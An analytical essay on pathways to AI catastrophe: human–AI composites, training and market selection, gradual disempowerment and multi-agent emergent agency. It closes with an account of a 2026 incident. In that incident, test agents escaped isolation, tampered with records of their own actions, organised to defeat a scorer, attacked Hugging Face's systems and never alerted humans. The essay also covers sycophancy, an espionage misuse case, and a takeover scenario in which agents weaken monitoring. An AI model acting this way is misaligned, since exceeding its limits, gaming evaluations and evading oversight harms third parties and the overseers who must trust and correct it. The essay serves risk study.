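Karnofsky was right that a very capable AI could work as a tool. Chatbots could answer questions on almost any subject before they could reliably complete a long task. His argument relied on how easily a programmer can leave out the instruction to act. But other programmers could easily put it back, and many soon did, so tool AI did not last as the default.

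Yudkowsky correctly expected people to build software that acts without asking. His reply was less accurate about what would be difficult. He treated a machine's grasp of what users want, and its ability to explain a plan to them, as components nobody knew how to build. Language models learned useful versions of both from human text, without the formal specification he asked for. However, his concern about answers people cannot check has become more pressing as models have improved.

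Gwern's prediction about the market has held up best. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) lists recent feats of AI, including moving a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That would have been impossible if a human had had to approve every edit. Gwern's claim about intelligence has held up less well, because much of what models know comes from predicting a fixed collection of text, though reinforcement learning has since added a good deal.

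Drexler can also claim some success. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as interacting services instead of a lone, inscrutable agent. Drexler notes that systems with many components have become dominant. Genewein and colleagues expect much cognitive work to become a commodity with interchangeable suppliers, which fits Drexler's idea of intelligence as a resource. But Ngo was right that general models would be more useful than a large set of specialists. A single model can plan, write and review a piece of software, so copies of the same model may fill the separate roles in a composite system.

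The claim that agents stay focused on bounded tasks is harder to defend. The OpenAI models that compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026 were taking an internal cybersecurity test, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The test had an end, but that did not limit the means the models used. Drexler could reply that the engineers should have enforced tighter limits, and he lists failures of this sort among the remaining engineering problems. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues instead that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whatever its engineers want. If so, some of the goal-directedness in a modern loop comes from the model and would remain if the scaffolding were removed.

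### When a person supplies the strategy

Software can supply memory and persistence, and a person can supply the strategy. In the best-known story of AI catastrophe, from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an AI system has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It understands its situation, plans around human resistance, and turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips.

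Suppose an AI system is extraordinarily good at organising production but has no strategy and doesn't understand its own situation. Someone who wants power breaks their plan into steps the system can perform, makes the decisions at critical moments, hides the work from the authorities and spreads the system wherever it increases their control. If they take over permanently, the result is an existential catastrophe that no AI planned.

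The modified story shows that the planning behind a catastrophe can come from outside the AI, but it makes the catastrophe look easier than it would be. If only the human can plan, the strategy is no better than a human's, and skill at making paperclips is not enough to defeat an army. The story is more plausible if the system is superhuman at something that brings power, such as hacking or persuasion, and more plausible still if it can also give strategic advice on request.

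A natural objection is that the human and the system together are an agent. The pair has advanced capability, makes plans and understands what power would do for it, so it has all three of Carlsmith's properties. On this view, the modified story has moved the agency but hasn't shown that catastrophe can happen without it.

The objection is right that the person and the system together meet the definition of functional agency as easily as the shop owner's loop does. But a burglar with a crowbar would meet it too, and nobody would conclude that crowbars are goal-directed. The argument for negligible risk was that *AI* would be weakly agentic. That argument is much weaker if the agent can be a composite system that includes a human, since humans will certainly go on having goals.

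### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code for espionage against about 30 organisations. The operators chose the targets and built the scaffolding. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90 percent of the operational work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign to decide whether to move to the next stage and which information to take. They also had to check the model's results, because it sometimes overstated what it had found.

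The goal belonged to the operators and presumably to their government. The operators concealed it from the model, which worked through tasks without knowing their purpose. The scaffolding kept records so that work could continue after an interruption. The case resembles the paperclip story in where the purpose lay but differs in who did the planning, because the model worked out many of the intermediate steps itself. Anthropic's percentages may understate the human share of the work, since the company could see only what happened on its own service.

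The campaign succeeded against only a few of its targets and was nowhere near a catastrophe. It matters here because a handful of human decisions was enough to direct a large amount of machine work. The operators did not need an AI system with its own interest in espionage, which would have made those decisions unnecessary.

### What changes if the composite is the agent

If the composite counts as the agent, existential risk may still depend on goal-directedness, but it does not depend on goal-directed AI. This matters in practice because a composite that includes a human has different strengths and weaknesses from an AI system that pursues its own goals.

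The more often a composite needs humans, the more they slow it down. If a project has 500 steps and a person spends one minute approving each, the approvals take more than eight hours, so one person can direct about one project a day. If the project needs only five approvals of ten minutes each, the same person can direct nine. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold each year, which would cut a billion-dollar workload to about $250,000 in six years. Human attention will not become cheaper nearly as fast, so it will increasingly limit how far a composite can grow. An AI agent with its own goals could keep growing as long as it could get more computers.

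A model can pass every test for hidden goals and still be the most capable part of a dangerous system, because the goal is in a text file or in somebody's head. Checking single requests may not reveal the danger either, if each one seems innocent. Investigators would have to look for patterns across many requests, which a company can do if it runs the model on its own computers, but not if the operators have their own copy. On the other hand, human conspirators have to pay for things and talk to each other, and any of them might inform the police.

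Those human weaknesses also allow more familiar kinds of prevention. Companies can close accounts, banks can freeze money, and courts can imprison people, all without anyone having to solve the problem of giving AI the right goals. But these measures work poorly when the operator is a government. Retraining the model could make it refuse more requests, but it would not change what the operators want, and they might switch to another model.

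The distinction weakens as people hand over more of the work. If the shop owner approves every step without reading it, the owner contributes little beyond the original line of text. Suppose the owner then loses interest, but the bills are paid automatically. The model still has no desire to survive, but when the software prompts the model for the next step toward a difficult objective, a good answer might be to renew the server contract, make a backup, or remove an employee's ability to interrupt the work. Instrumental convergence applies to the plan even if the model has no preference about whether anyone follows it. Whether these steps are carried out depends on which actions the owner allowed the software, at the start, to run without approval.

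## Optimization by developers, training and markets

The shop owner wrote down an objective, but a system can also be very good at producing an outcome that nobody wrote down and that nothing in the system represents, because a process outside it keeps selecting whatever produces that outcome. This selection happens to AI systems in training, when companies decide which models to release, and when firms that use AI compete.

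### Optimized without optimizing

Influenza viruses are good at getting past human immune systems, but they do not plan. A virus has no brain and no model of its host. When it copies itself inside a cell it makes errors, and a few of these change its surface proteins so that people's antibodies no longer recognise them. Variants with such changes infect more people and become more common. Suppose a variant starts with one in every 1,000 infections, and each case of it causes 10 percent more new cases than a case of the older strain. After *n* rounds of infection, the ratio of the new variant to the old strain is

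*(1/999) × 1.1ⁿ*

This passes 1 after about 73 rounds, or less than ten months if a round takes four days.

Optimization means selecting, from many options, those that score highest on some measure. A virus is *optimized* by selection across the whole population of viruses, whereas a chess engine is *optimizing* because it selects among possible moves itself. The engine can therefore find a good move in a position that has never occurred before. A single virus particle cannot adapt to a new drug, and the drug loses its effect only if another particle happens to carry a mutation that makes it resistant and leaves more copies.

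Selection can also produce systems that optimize. Evolution, for example, produced humans, who make plans, many of which have nothing to do with leaving descendants. An AI system shaped by selection might therefore have goals, but we do not need to assume that it does to explain the behaviour that selection produced.

| Level | What varies | What tends to survive | Who could change the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
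| Training | A model's responses | Responses that earn a high reward score | The developer's engineers |
| Product development | Versions of a model | Versions that users like and pay for | Managers and regulators |
| Market | Firms | Firms that cut costs and grow | Governments, usually several together |

An engineer can remove a reward signal in an afternoon. No single government can change what makes firms competitive across the world.

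### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

A change in what training rewarded probably made GPT-4o more sycophantic. In one stage of training, several reward signals score the model's responses, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, noted that the company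 had not used such data as an additional reward before. Lowe considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

A small calculation shows how changes that look harmless separately can tip the balance together. Suppose that a frank reply scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, that a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9, and that training combines the two scores with a weight *w* on approval:

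*reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval*

The frank reply wins as long as *w* is below one third. Suppose *w* starts at zero and two changes each add 0.2. If engineers test each change separately, the frank reply wins both times, but with both changes *w* is 0.4 and the flattering reply wins. This can happen without the model having approval as a goal.

OpenAI then selected the flattering version for release. It had done well in standard evaluations and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' reaction. The A/B test measured user ratings, among other things, so it partly checked whether training had increased what the new signal rewarded. A test independent of that signal would have been more likely to catch the sycophancy.

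By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the episode lasted about five days, and 500 million people were using the service each week.

The correction was quick because the flattery was obvious, the old version was available, and the model did not resist. A subtler fault, such as making users slightly more dependent each month, could have passed the same tests and might have drawn few complaints. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let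 behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. Those promises may matter more than the rollback because they change what the company selects for.

### Getting what we can measure

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes how the same mechanism could operate across a whole society. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But it has no quick way to measure whether it has helped Bob decide if Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Christiano draws similar contrasts for other institutions, such as between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, or between increasing someone's wealth on paper and increasing their real control over resources.

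Institutions already favour what they can measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency because it can search far more strategies. A police chief who compares ten patrol schedules will probably choose one that reduces crime. A system that compares a million policies will also find some that make crimes harder to report, and these may score best.

In Christiano's account, people at first notice such problems and improve the measures. As the systems become more complicated, people can no longer improve the measures without help, so they give that job to AI as well, and this AI also learns from a measurable target. He attributes the optimization to training and to the institutions that set the targets, and eventually to millions of AI systems pursuing simple goals.

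He gives several reasons why people would not stop this. They really would be getting richer for a while, and experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong. There might never be a moment when everyone recognised a crisis. A country that slowed down alone would soon fall behind economically and militarily.

The loss becomes permanent when human reasoning can no longer compete with manipulation that keeps improving by trial and error. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then people would have no alternative to the system, and it could stop them from reversing the change. He added that almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world would not want it reversed. This explanation assumes that the AI systems have preferences of their own, which is hardly necessary for the earlier part of the story.

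*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether this scenario is likely enough to worry about. History could help answer that, since bureaucracies have long pursued bad measures. The GPT-4o update is a small example of the early stage, in which people notice a bad measure and fix it. It doesn't support the prediction that bad measures will eventually become too difficult to fix.

### Competition that no single firm controls

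Market competition has a larger role in AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Critch calls a process *robust* if it continues when someone interferes with one participant, and *agent-agnostic* if it hardly matters who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times.

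Critch's main story, the Production Web, begins with software that helps managers run companies. The software becomes good enough to direct staff itself, and companies without it fall behind. Highly automated firms in mining, construction and utilities start to trade mostly with one another. One of them develops software that can improve the management software, and within a few years nearly all human workers have retired on generous terms. Goods become plentiful and very cheap.

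In another version of the story, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up, whereas in the original, companies stop using banks. All three versions end the same way. The optimization comes from competition, which rewards whichever firm produces faster, and repairing one company or one AI system doesn't remove that reward. If automated firms start with 1 percent of an industry and grow by 30 percent a year while the rest grow by 2 percent, the automated firms will have half the industry after about 19 years, even if no existing firm changes its methods.

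Some people in the story try to stop the process. But courts judge monopolies by whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting cheap goods. Countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose importance. Eventually, a shutdown would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The loss becomes permanent because the firms' facilities are well defended and meet people's basic needs. The firms go on to use up things that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humanity dies out.

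That last step needs an explanation beyond cheap goods and weak regulation, because a fully automated company could still serve its shareholders, who need breathable air. Critch says the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that training shaped to produce successful business practices. So in his story the firms' AI systems are already misaligned with their owners, and competition mainly explains why people deploy them anyway and cannot withdraw them. He recommends making AI systems give more weight to human survival and reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level.

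### The economy, culture and the state

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) try to explain how people could lose control without such a hidden divergence. People influence society partly through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need them to take part. A government that mistreats its soldiers may have no army, and a company that drives away its workers cannot produce anything. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both kinds of influence by replacing human labour and thought.

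The economic loop begins when firms replace workers with AI. Wages then make up a smaller part of total income, so what workers want to buy matters less to firms. As firms also hand decisions over to AI, fewer people are left who can object to the next replacement.

Culture has its own process of selection, in which stories, customs and ideologies spread if people repeat them. The paper argues that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive, because a society that failed to do so could not last. If AI does the work and produces much of the content, ideas that are bad for people can spread without destroying the society that holds them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a critical response to the paper, endorses this point.

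In the political loop, the state becomes less dependent on its citizens. A general strike quickly threatens the budget of a government funded mostly by taxes on wages. The government could ignore the strike if automated companies provided most of its revenue and machines did its policing and paperwork. Kulveit and colleagues think such a state might be very effective but have little reason to respond to the people it governs.

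The loops reinforce one another. Companies with more economic power have more influence over laws and public opinion, and changes in opinion can make further automation easier. The optimization comes from selection among firms, states and ideas. Kulveit and colleagues think people would not stop this process because each decision to replace people with AI makes sense to whoever makes it, and anyone who refuses risks losing their place to a competitor. People's loss of influence would be permanent if institutions no longer needed anything from them, because they would have nothing they could threaten to withhold.

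### Accumulating damage

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes an *accumulative hypothesis*, in which many AI-related harms, none of them existential, gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse from which humanity cannot recover.

Her illustration is set in 2035. AI-made propaganda has divided the public, criminals use insecure household devices to attack infrastructure, and governments watch everyone. Trading programs have made markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power to parts of three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust the news or their governments cannot agree on a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

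This account involves less optimization than the others. Companies, governments and criminals each pursue their own aims, and the combined effects cause the damage. People fail to stop it because each harm looks manageable and is a different authority's responsibility. The hardest part to explain is why the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread everywhere, but most economies recovered within a few years, and connections between countries also helped them share vaccines and supplies.

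Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must give separate reasons why people would fail to intervene, adapt and rebuild. They apply a similar test to gradual disempowerment, which requires that people have both delegated decisions to AI and lost every realistic means of taking them back.

### Whether owners, voters and protesters could stop it

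Critics of gradual disempowerment often accept that ordinary workers could lose influence, but doubt that everyone would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that a state may care less about citizens whose labour it does not need. On this view, power would probably pass to a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. It is hard to see how they would lose control too, as long as AI systems obey them.

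David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, answered in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that kings once owned practically everything in their countries, and many still became figureheads. This shows that formal ownership is not enough to keep power. But Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were overthrown and executed by organised opponents who wanted to govern in their place. AI without goals would not be such an opponent. If executives became figureheads, either other people had taken their power or the AI systems had aims of their own.

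Another criticism is that owners and voters would have AI advisers. A good adviser could tell shareholders that their company was cheating customers, so that they could go to court, or tell voters that a new law would weaken them, so that they could vote accordingly. One reply is that advisers may mislead the people they serve, as in Christiano's scenario, where they manipulate investors into thinking that their money is making a difference. The GPT-4o update suggests how this might happen without any plan to deceive, since an adviser whose training rewards approval may learn to be reassuring. This reply works only if developers have failed to make the advisers honest.

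Duvenaud goes further, arguing that people could lose control even if every AI system does exactly what it's told. Even with good advice, countries would still compete. A finance minister might understand that automation was making citizens less powerful, but still fear that the country would fall behind if it stopped. Governments sometimes solve such problems together, as when they agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But those chemicals had affordable substitutes, and no country expected to lose a war by giving them up.

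The history of automation also offers some reassurance. Around 1900, about four in ten American workers were in farming, and now fewer than one in fifty are. The people whom tractors replaced found other jobs and kept their votes. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people with others to move to, whereas AI may become better than people at nearly all cognitive work. This is a good reason not to rely on the historical record, because industrial states still needed millions of workers and soldiers. But the argument then depends on a forecast that AI will replace almost everyone.

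The most general criticism comes from the philosopher Petr Jedlička, who objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh use only feedback that makes matters worse, so society in their accounts slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100, AI-related harms remove six points a year, and repairs restore four. Resilience will fall to 60 in 20 years. If people respond to the visible damage by restoring six points a year instead, the decline stops. Jedlička expects public reactions to alter the course of events in this way, and thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict before such AI exists.

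This is a serious weakness in any prediction of smooth decline, but a lesser one in the claim that decline is possible. Kasirzadeh mentions feedback that keeps an escalating process in check and asks what would warn people that the feedback was about to fail, but her scenario never shows it succeeding. Christiano expects populist movements for reform, and in one version of Critch's story people ask their governments to shut the companies down. Opposition could also make things worse, because a government that fears unrest has another reason to automate its police.

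### Whether this route needs AI with goals

None of these accounts requires an AI system that seeks power for itself from the start, but they differ in how much agency they require. Kasirzadeh's account requires the least, since people can cause harm by misusing propaganda software and trading programs or failing to supervise them. Critch's companies, by contrast, negotiate, plan construction and eventually defend their factories against people.

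Readers have disagreed about how to classify Christiano's post. A LessWrong discussion, *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow"*, rejects the idea that the systems in the first part lack agency, and *Sam Clarke's Shortform* also summarises the scenario as one about many agentic systems. A summary in the LessWrong discussion separates systems "just trying to do their jobs very well" from systems that act against people to take control. Christiano put the second kind in the second part of his post, on AI that seeks influence, but he saw no clean line between the two. For example, a law enforcement system that suppresses complaints to improve its score may soon have reason to suppress an investigation of itself.

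Complete disempowerment probably requires AI systems that are strongly goal-directed in their jobs, but they need not have any aim beyond those jobs. Suppose that tool-like AI allows a company of 1,000 people to operate with 50, who decide what to ask the AI and combine its outputs. Those 50 people can still resign, strike or inform a newspaper, and each of them matters more to the company than before. The company stops needing people only when software can also do their jobs, over months and in unfamiliar conditions. Scaffolding around a weakly agentic model might achieve this, but the combined system would then be strongly goal-directed.

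Even if AI systems were only weakly agentic, markets would therefore still favour automation, and most people could still lose their bargaining power. But some people would remain necessary, and they could quarrel, change sides or die, so the result would probably look more like rule by a small elite than the end of human control. That outcome could last a long time, but it would be easier to reverse than one in which nobody was necessary.

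Competition also weakens premise 2 of the argument for negligible risk, because it can keep pushing towards a harmful outcome despite attempts to stop it, even if no AI system is pursuing that outcome. One way to monitor this danger would be to track how much of a country's production, tax revenue and military strength still depends on people who could refuse to cooperate.

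## Large populations of moderately agentic systems

Competition usually takes years to reshape an economy, because some firms have to grow and others fail. But groups of AI systems can change their behaviour within hours by sharing information, dividing up work and copying one another. If a group can pursue an outcome that none of its members would pursue alone, a developer could test each system separately, find no dangerous goals, and still release a dangerous group.

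### From a crash to a common goal

A group can do harm without pursuing a goal. During the Flash Crash of May 2010, according to American regulators, an investment company used a program to sell 75,000 share-index contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program kept its sales at about 9 percent of all trading in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the overall volume, so the program sold faster, even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts.

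The exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. The programs together caused the crash, but neither the group nor any single program was optimizing for lower prices, and none looked for another way to lower them after the pause.

*Group-level optimization* occurs when a group's combined behaviour keeps selecting actions that produce some outcome, and adjusts to keep producing it when circumstances change. The members may or may not aim at that outcome. Pricing software comes closer to this than the trading programs did. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI systems fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and includes a case study of German petrol stations. Economists found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose if both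 adopted pricing software but not if only one did. If each program learns that its rival soon matches any price cut, both can settle on high prices without anyone telling them to collude.

The report also lists *emergent agency*, the possibility that a group becomes an agent in its own right, as a separate source of risk. Hammond has since helped define emergent agency mathematically.

### A goal that neither part has

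*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as a collective agent if treating its joint behaviour as the rational pursuit of a goal correctly predicts what the group does, even after someone alters the members or their environment.

Their simplest example is an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning. One part, the actor, chooses an action *a*. The other part, the critic, supplies a function *q* that predicts how much reward each action will bring. Their objectives are different:

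*actor: make the predicted reward q(a) as high as possible*

*critic: make q(a) as close as possible to the actual reward*

Suppose that action A gives a reward of 3 and action B gives 8, but the critic starts by predicting 5 for A and 4 for B. The actor chooses A, the critic lowers its prediction for A to 3, and the actor switches to B. If the reward for B later falls to 1, the pair will switch back to A. The actor's objective is a high prediction and the critic's is an accurate one, so the two maximize the actual reward only in combination, and an inspector who examined just one of them would not find that goal.

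A definition like this could include too much, since even a rock behaves like an agent that is indifferent to everything. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if it behaves differently when the workings of the rest of the system change. They prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if each member's policy would stay the same whatever else changed, provided that the group-level description keeps all the information on which the group acts. A thousand copies of Grace's tidying machine, each following the same fixed rules, would therefore not form a non-trivial agent. Some members have to adapt, but the actor and critic example shows that they need not do so in pursuit of the group's goal.

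Whether a population behaves like a single agent can also depend on how it combines its members' choices. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. When each country adopted its median vote, these predictions had 88.6 percent less error than assuming that pollution would not change. The reduction was 95 percent under a system that charges voters for the effect of their votes on others. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the predictions were 9.3 percent worse than assuming no change.

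### How groups gain abilities and goals

Division of labour can give a group abilities that its members lack. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills and access, none of them generally intelligent. It compares such groups to companies and to financial markets, where prices combine information that no single trader has. For example, an agent that can judge contracts but not spend money could work with one that can spend money but not judge contracts. Testing each agent separately would not reveal that they can do business together.

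Sharing information can also change what a group prefers. If each agent independently has a 60 percent chance of choosing a biased answer, a majority vote will select that answer about 75 percent of the time with 11 agents and about 98 percent of the time with 101. Real interactions are less predictable. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that when language models had to coordinate, their interaction could amplify or reverse individual biases, or create new ones. The effect changed with the size of the group, sometimes abruptly, so a test on a small group may not predict well how a large one will behave.

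Imitation spreads whatever behaviour appears to work, even though it may be bad for everyone. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested three fairly small commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, in games where individual and group interests conflict, such as a public goods game. Players in this game can keep their money or put it in a shared pot, which grows and is then split equally among everyone. If the pot doubles, a player gets back half of each coin contributed in a group of four, but only about 3 percent in a group of 64. Everyone would be better off if everyone contributed, but players who keep their money always do best within their own group.

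In the experiment, strategies that earned more became more common in the next generation, and the researchers repeated the process 100 times. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and welfare collapsed in all three games. Groups of four cooperated more and did much better in the public goods game and a game about sharing a limited resource, but not in a game about avoiding a collective loss. These results suggest that it is risky to let large numbers of agents learn from one another's success. They also make conspiracies seem somewhat less likely, because a large group of selfish agents would have trouble organising anything that required sacrifices.

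Agents can also receive goals from other agents. As Miehling and colleagues point out, when one agent divides a task and assigns part of it to another, the pair has some freedom to choose its own goals, even if each agent only chooses how to carry out the goal it receives. The user's original instruction constrains each new subgoal less as the chain of delegation gets longer. If every handover had a 95 percent chance of preserving the user's restrictions, a chain of 14 handovers would preserve them less than half the time.

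### The Hugging Face incident

All of these mechanisms appeared in July 2026, when more than a thousand AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate began working together. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and inferred the agents' beliefs and motives from the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

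OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve hidden data called a flag. Roughly 30 to 40 percent of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, which the designers did not plan. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

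OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, many of which ran for days. Some got past the barriers meant to isolate them, and some later tampered with records of their own actions. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a request for help where others could find it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

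The agents soon obtained correct flags without solving the tasks and could have submitted them for a perfect score. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include. OpenAI says the effort did not improve their scores.

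#### Organisation and sacrifice

About ten hours after the board began, its founder gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger computing budget. The new agent became the main organiser. METR estimates that this agent sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it.

The agents also developed rules for working together. They claimed ownership of shared files, announced risky steps so that others could veto them, and began signing messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes. The first mailbox never received a message, but other agents copied the second design. Coordination still broke down often. One agent waited only about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead, and others complained that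 their peers had ignored requests to pause.

Some experiments could succeed only if an agent risked failing its own task. The organiser appointed recruiters, who looked for volunteers with little budget left and sometimes pressured them. One volunteer tried something that might crash it permanently and never reported back, and the others then warned against repeating the test. Another agreed to end its run early although it had a very large budget left. But the agent that first proposed one kind of experiment dropped its own version minutes before finishing, because it estimated the risk to its task at more than 10 percent.

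#### Why they attacked Hugging Face

The attack grew out of this search for information about the scorer. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way into part of Hugging Face's systems, another confirmed it, and hundreds abandoned other projects to help. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined in.

METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the results closely.

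| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploration in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but few changed their behavior. A handful refused to take part. In one case, an agent asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed. Other agents could also lead an agent to set aside its scruples. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had no permission to harm real systems, then carried on when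 another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

#### How it ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process shut them down but does not know which one. The attack dwindled, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July, when a security alert led the company to start shutting down the tests.

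The damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. The defenders also benefited from automation, because the company's staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

### What the group added

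No agent in the incident needed a goal that outlasted its own run. The founder passed on its notes as its budget ran down, and its successor continued the project. The goal persisted on the message board from one run to the next, much as it did in the log in the shop owner's loop.

Agents resumed writing shared notes after their existing ones were erased. In early July, OpenAI accidentally wiped an earlier message board that agents had been using since May, while repairing the software involved. Within days of the tests restarting, agents had created two new boards, and the founder of the larger one did not know about the other. This suggests that the models had learned a general habit of looking for collaborators.

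METR believes the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. Some experiments required one agent to fail while others watched. But the group never achieved its main aim, and a lone agent that simply submitted its flag would have done better. The investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

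The agents' generosity is harder to explain. METR saw no clear cases of free-riding, whereas selfish strategies took over in the large groups in the social-dilemma experiment. One difference is that the experiment repeatedly favoured strategies that earned more, while nothing on the message board eliminated agents for helping others. The agents were also mostly copies of one model with similar problems, so a cheat that one agent found might work for the others. OpenAI suspects that training some models to work in teams taught them to cooperate when they should have worked alone.

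### Three interpretations

The most alarming interpretation came from Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, who wrote in a personal commentary that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating AI systems were known for six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The earlier cases involved single agents that edited a test or read an answer file. Cotra thinks another similar jump in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness could lead agents to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company, and expects them to be capable of this within about six months. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring, and eventually control the development of later systems that governments and armies depend on.

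"More than half" is a judgement about how far behaviour has moved, not a probability of takeover, and the remaining steps may be much harder than those already taken. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs of intent to hide from people. They also depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off. Cotra accepts that the agents were not trying hard to be secretive, but is not much reassured, because the next group might try hard.

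Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that training gives agents goals based on succeeding at tasks. Such an agent tries to complete its current task, repeats the kinds of actions that training rewarded, and seeks abilities that would make it more successful in general. Alexander compares this to the paperclip maximizer, which also did only what someone told it to do.

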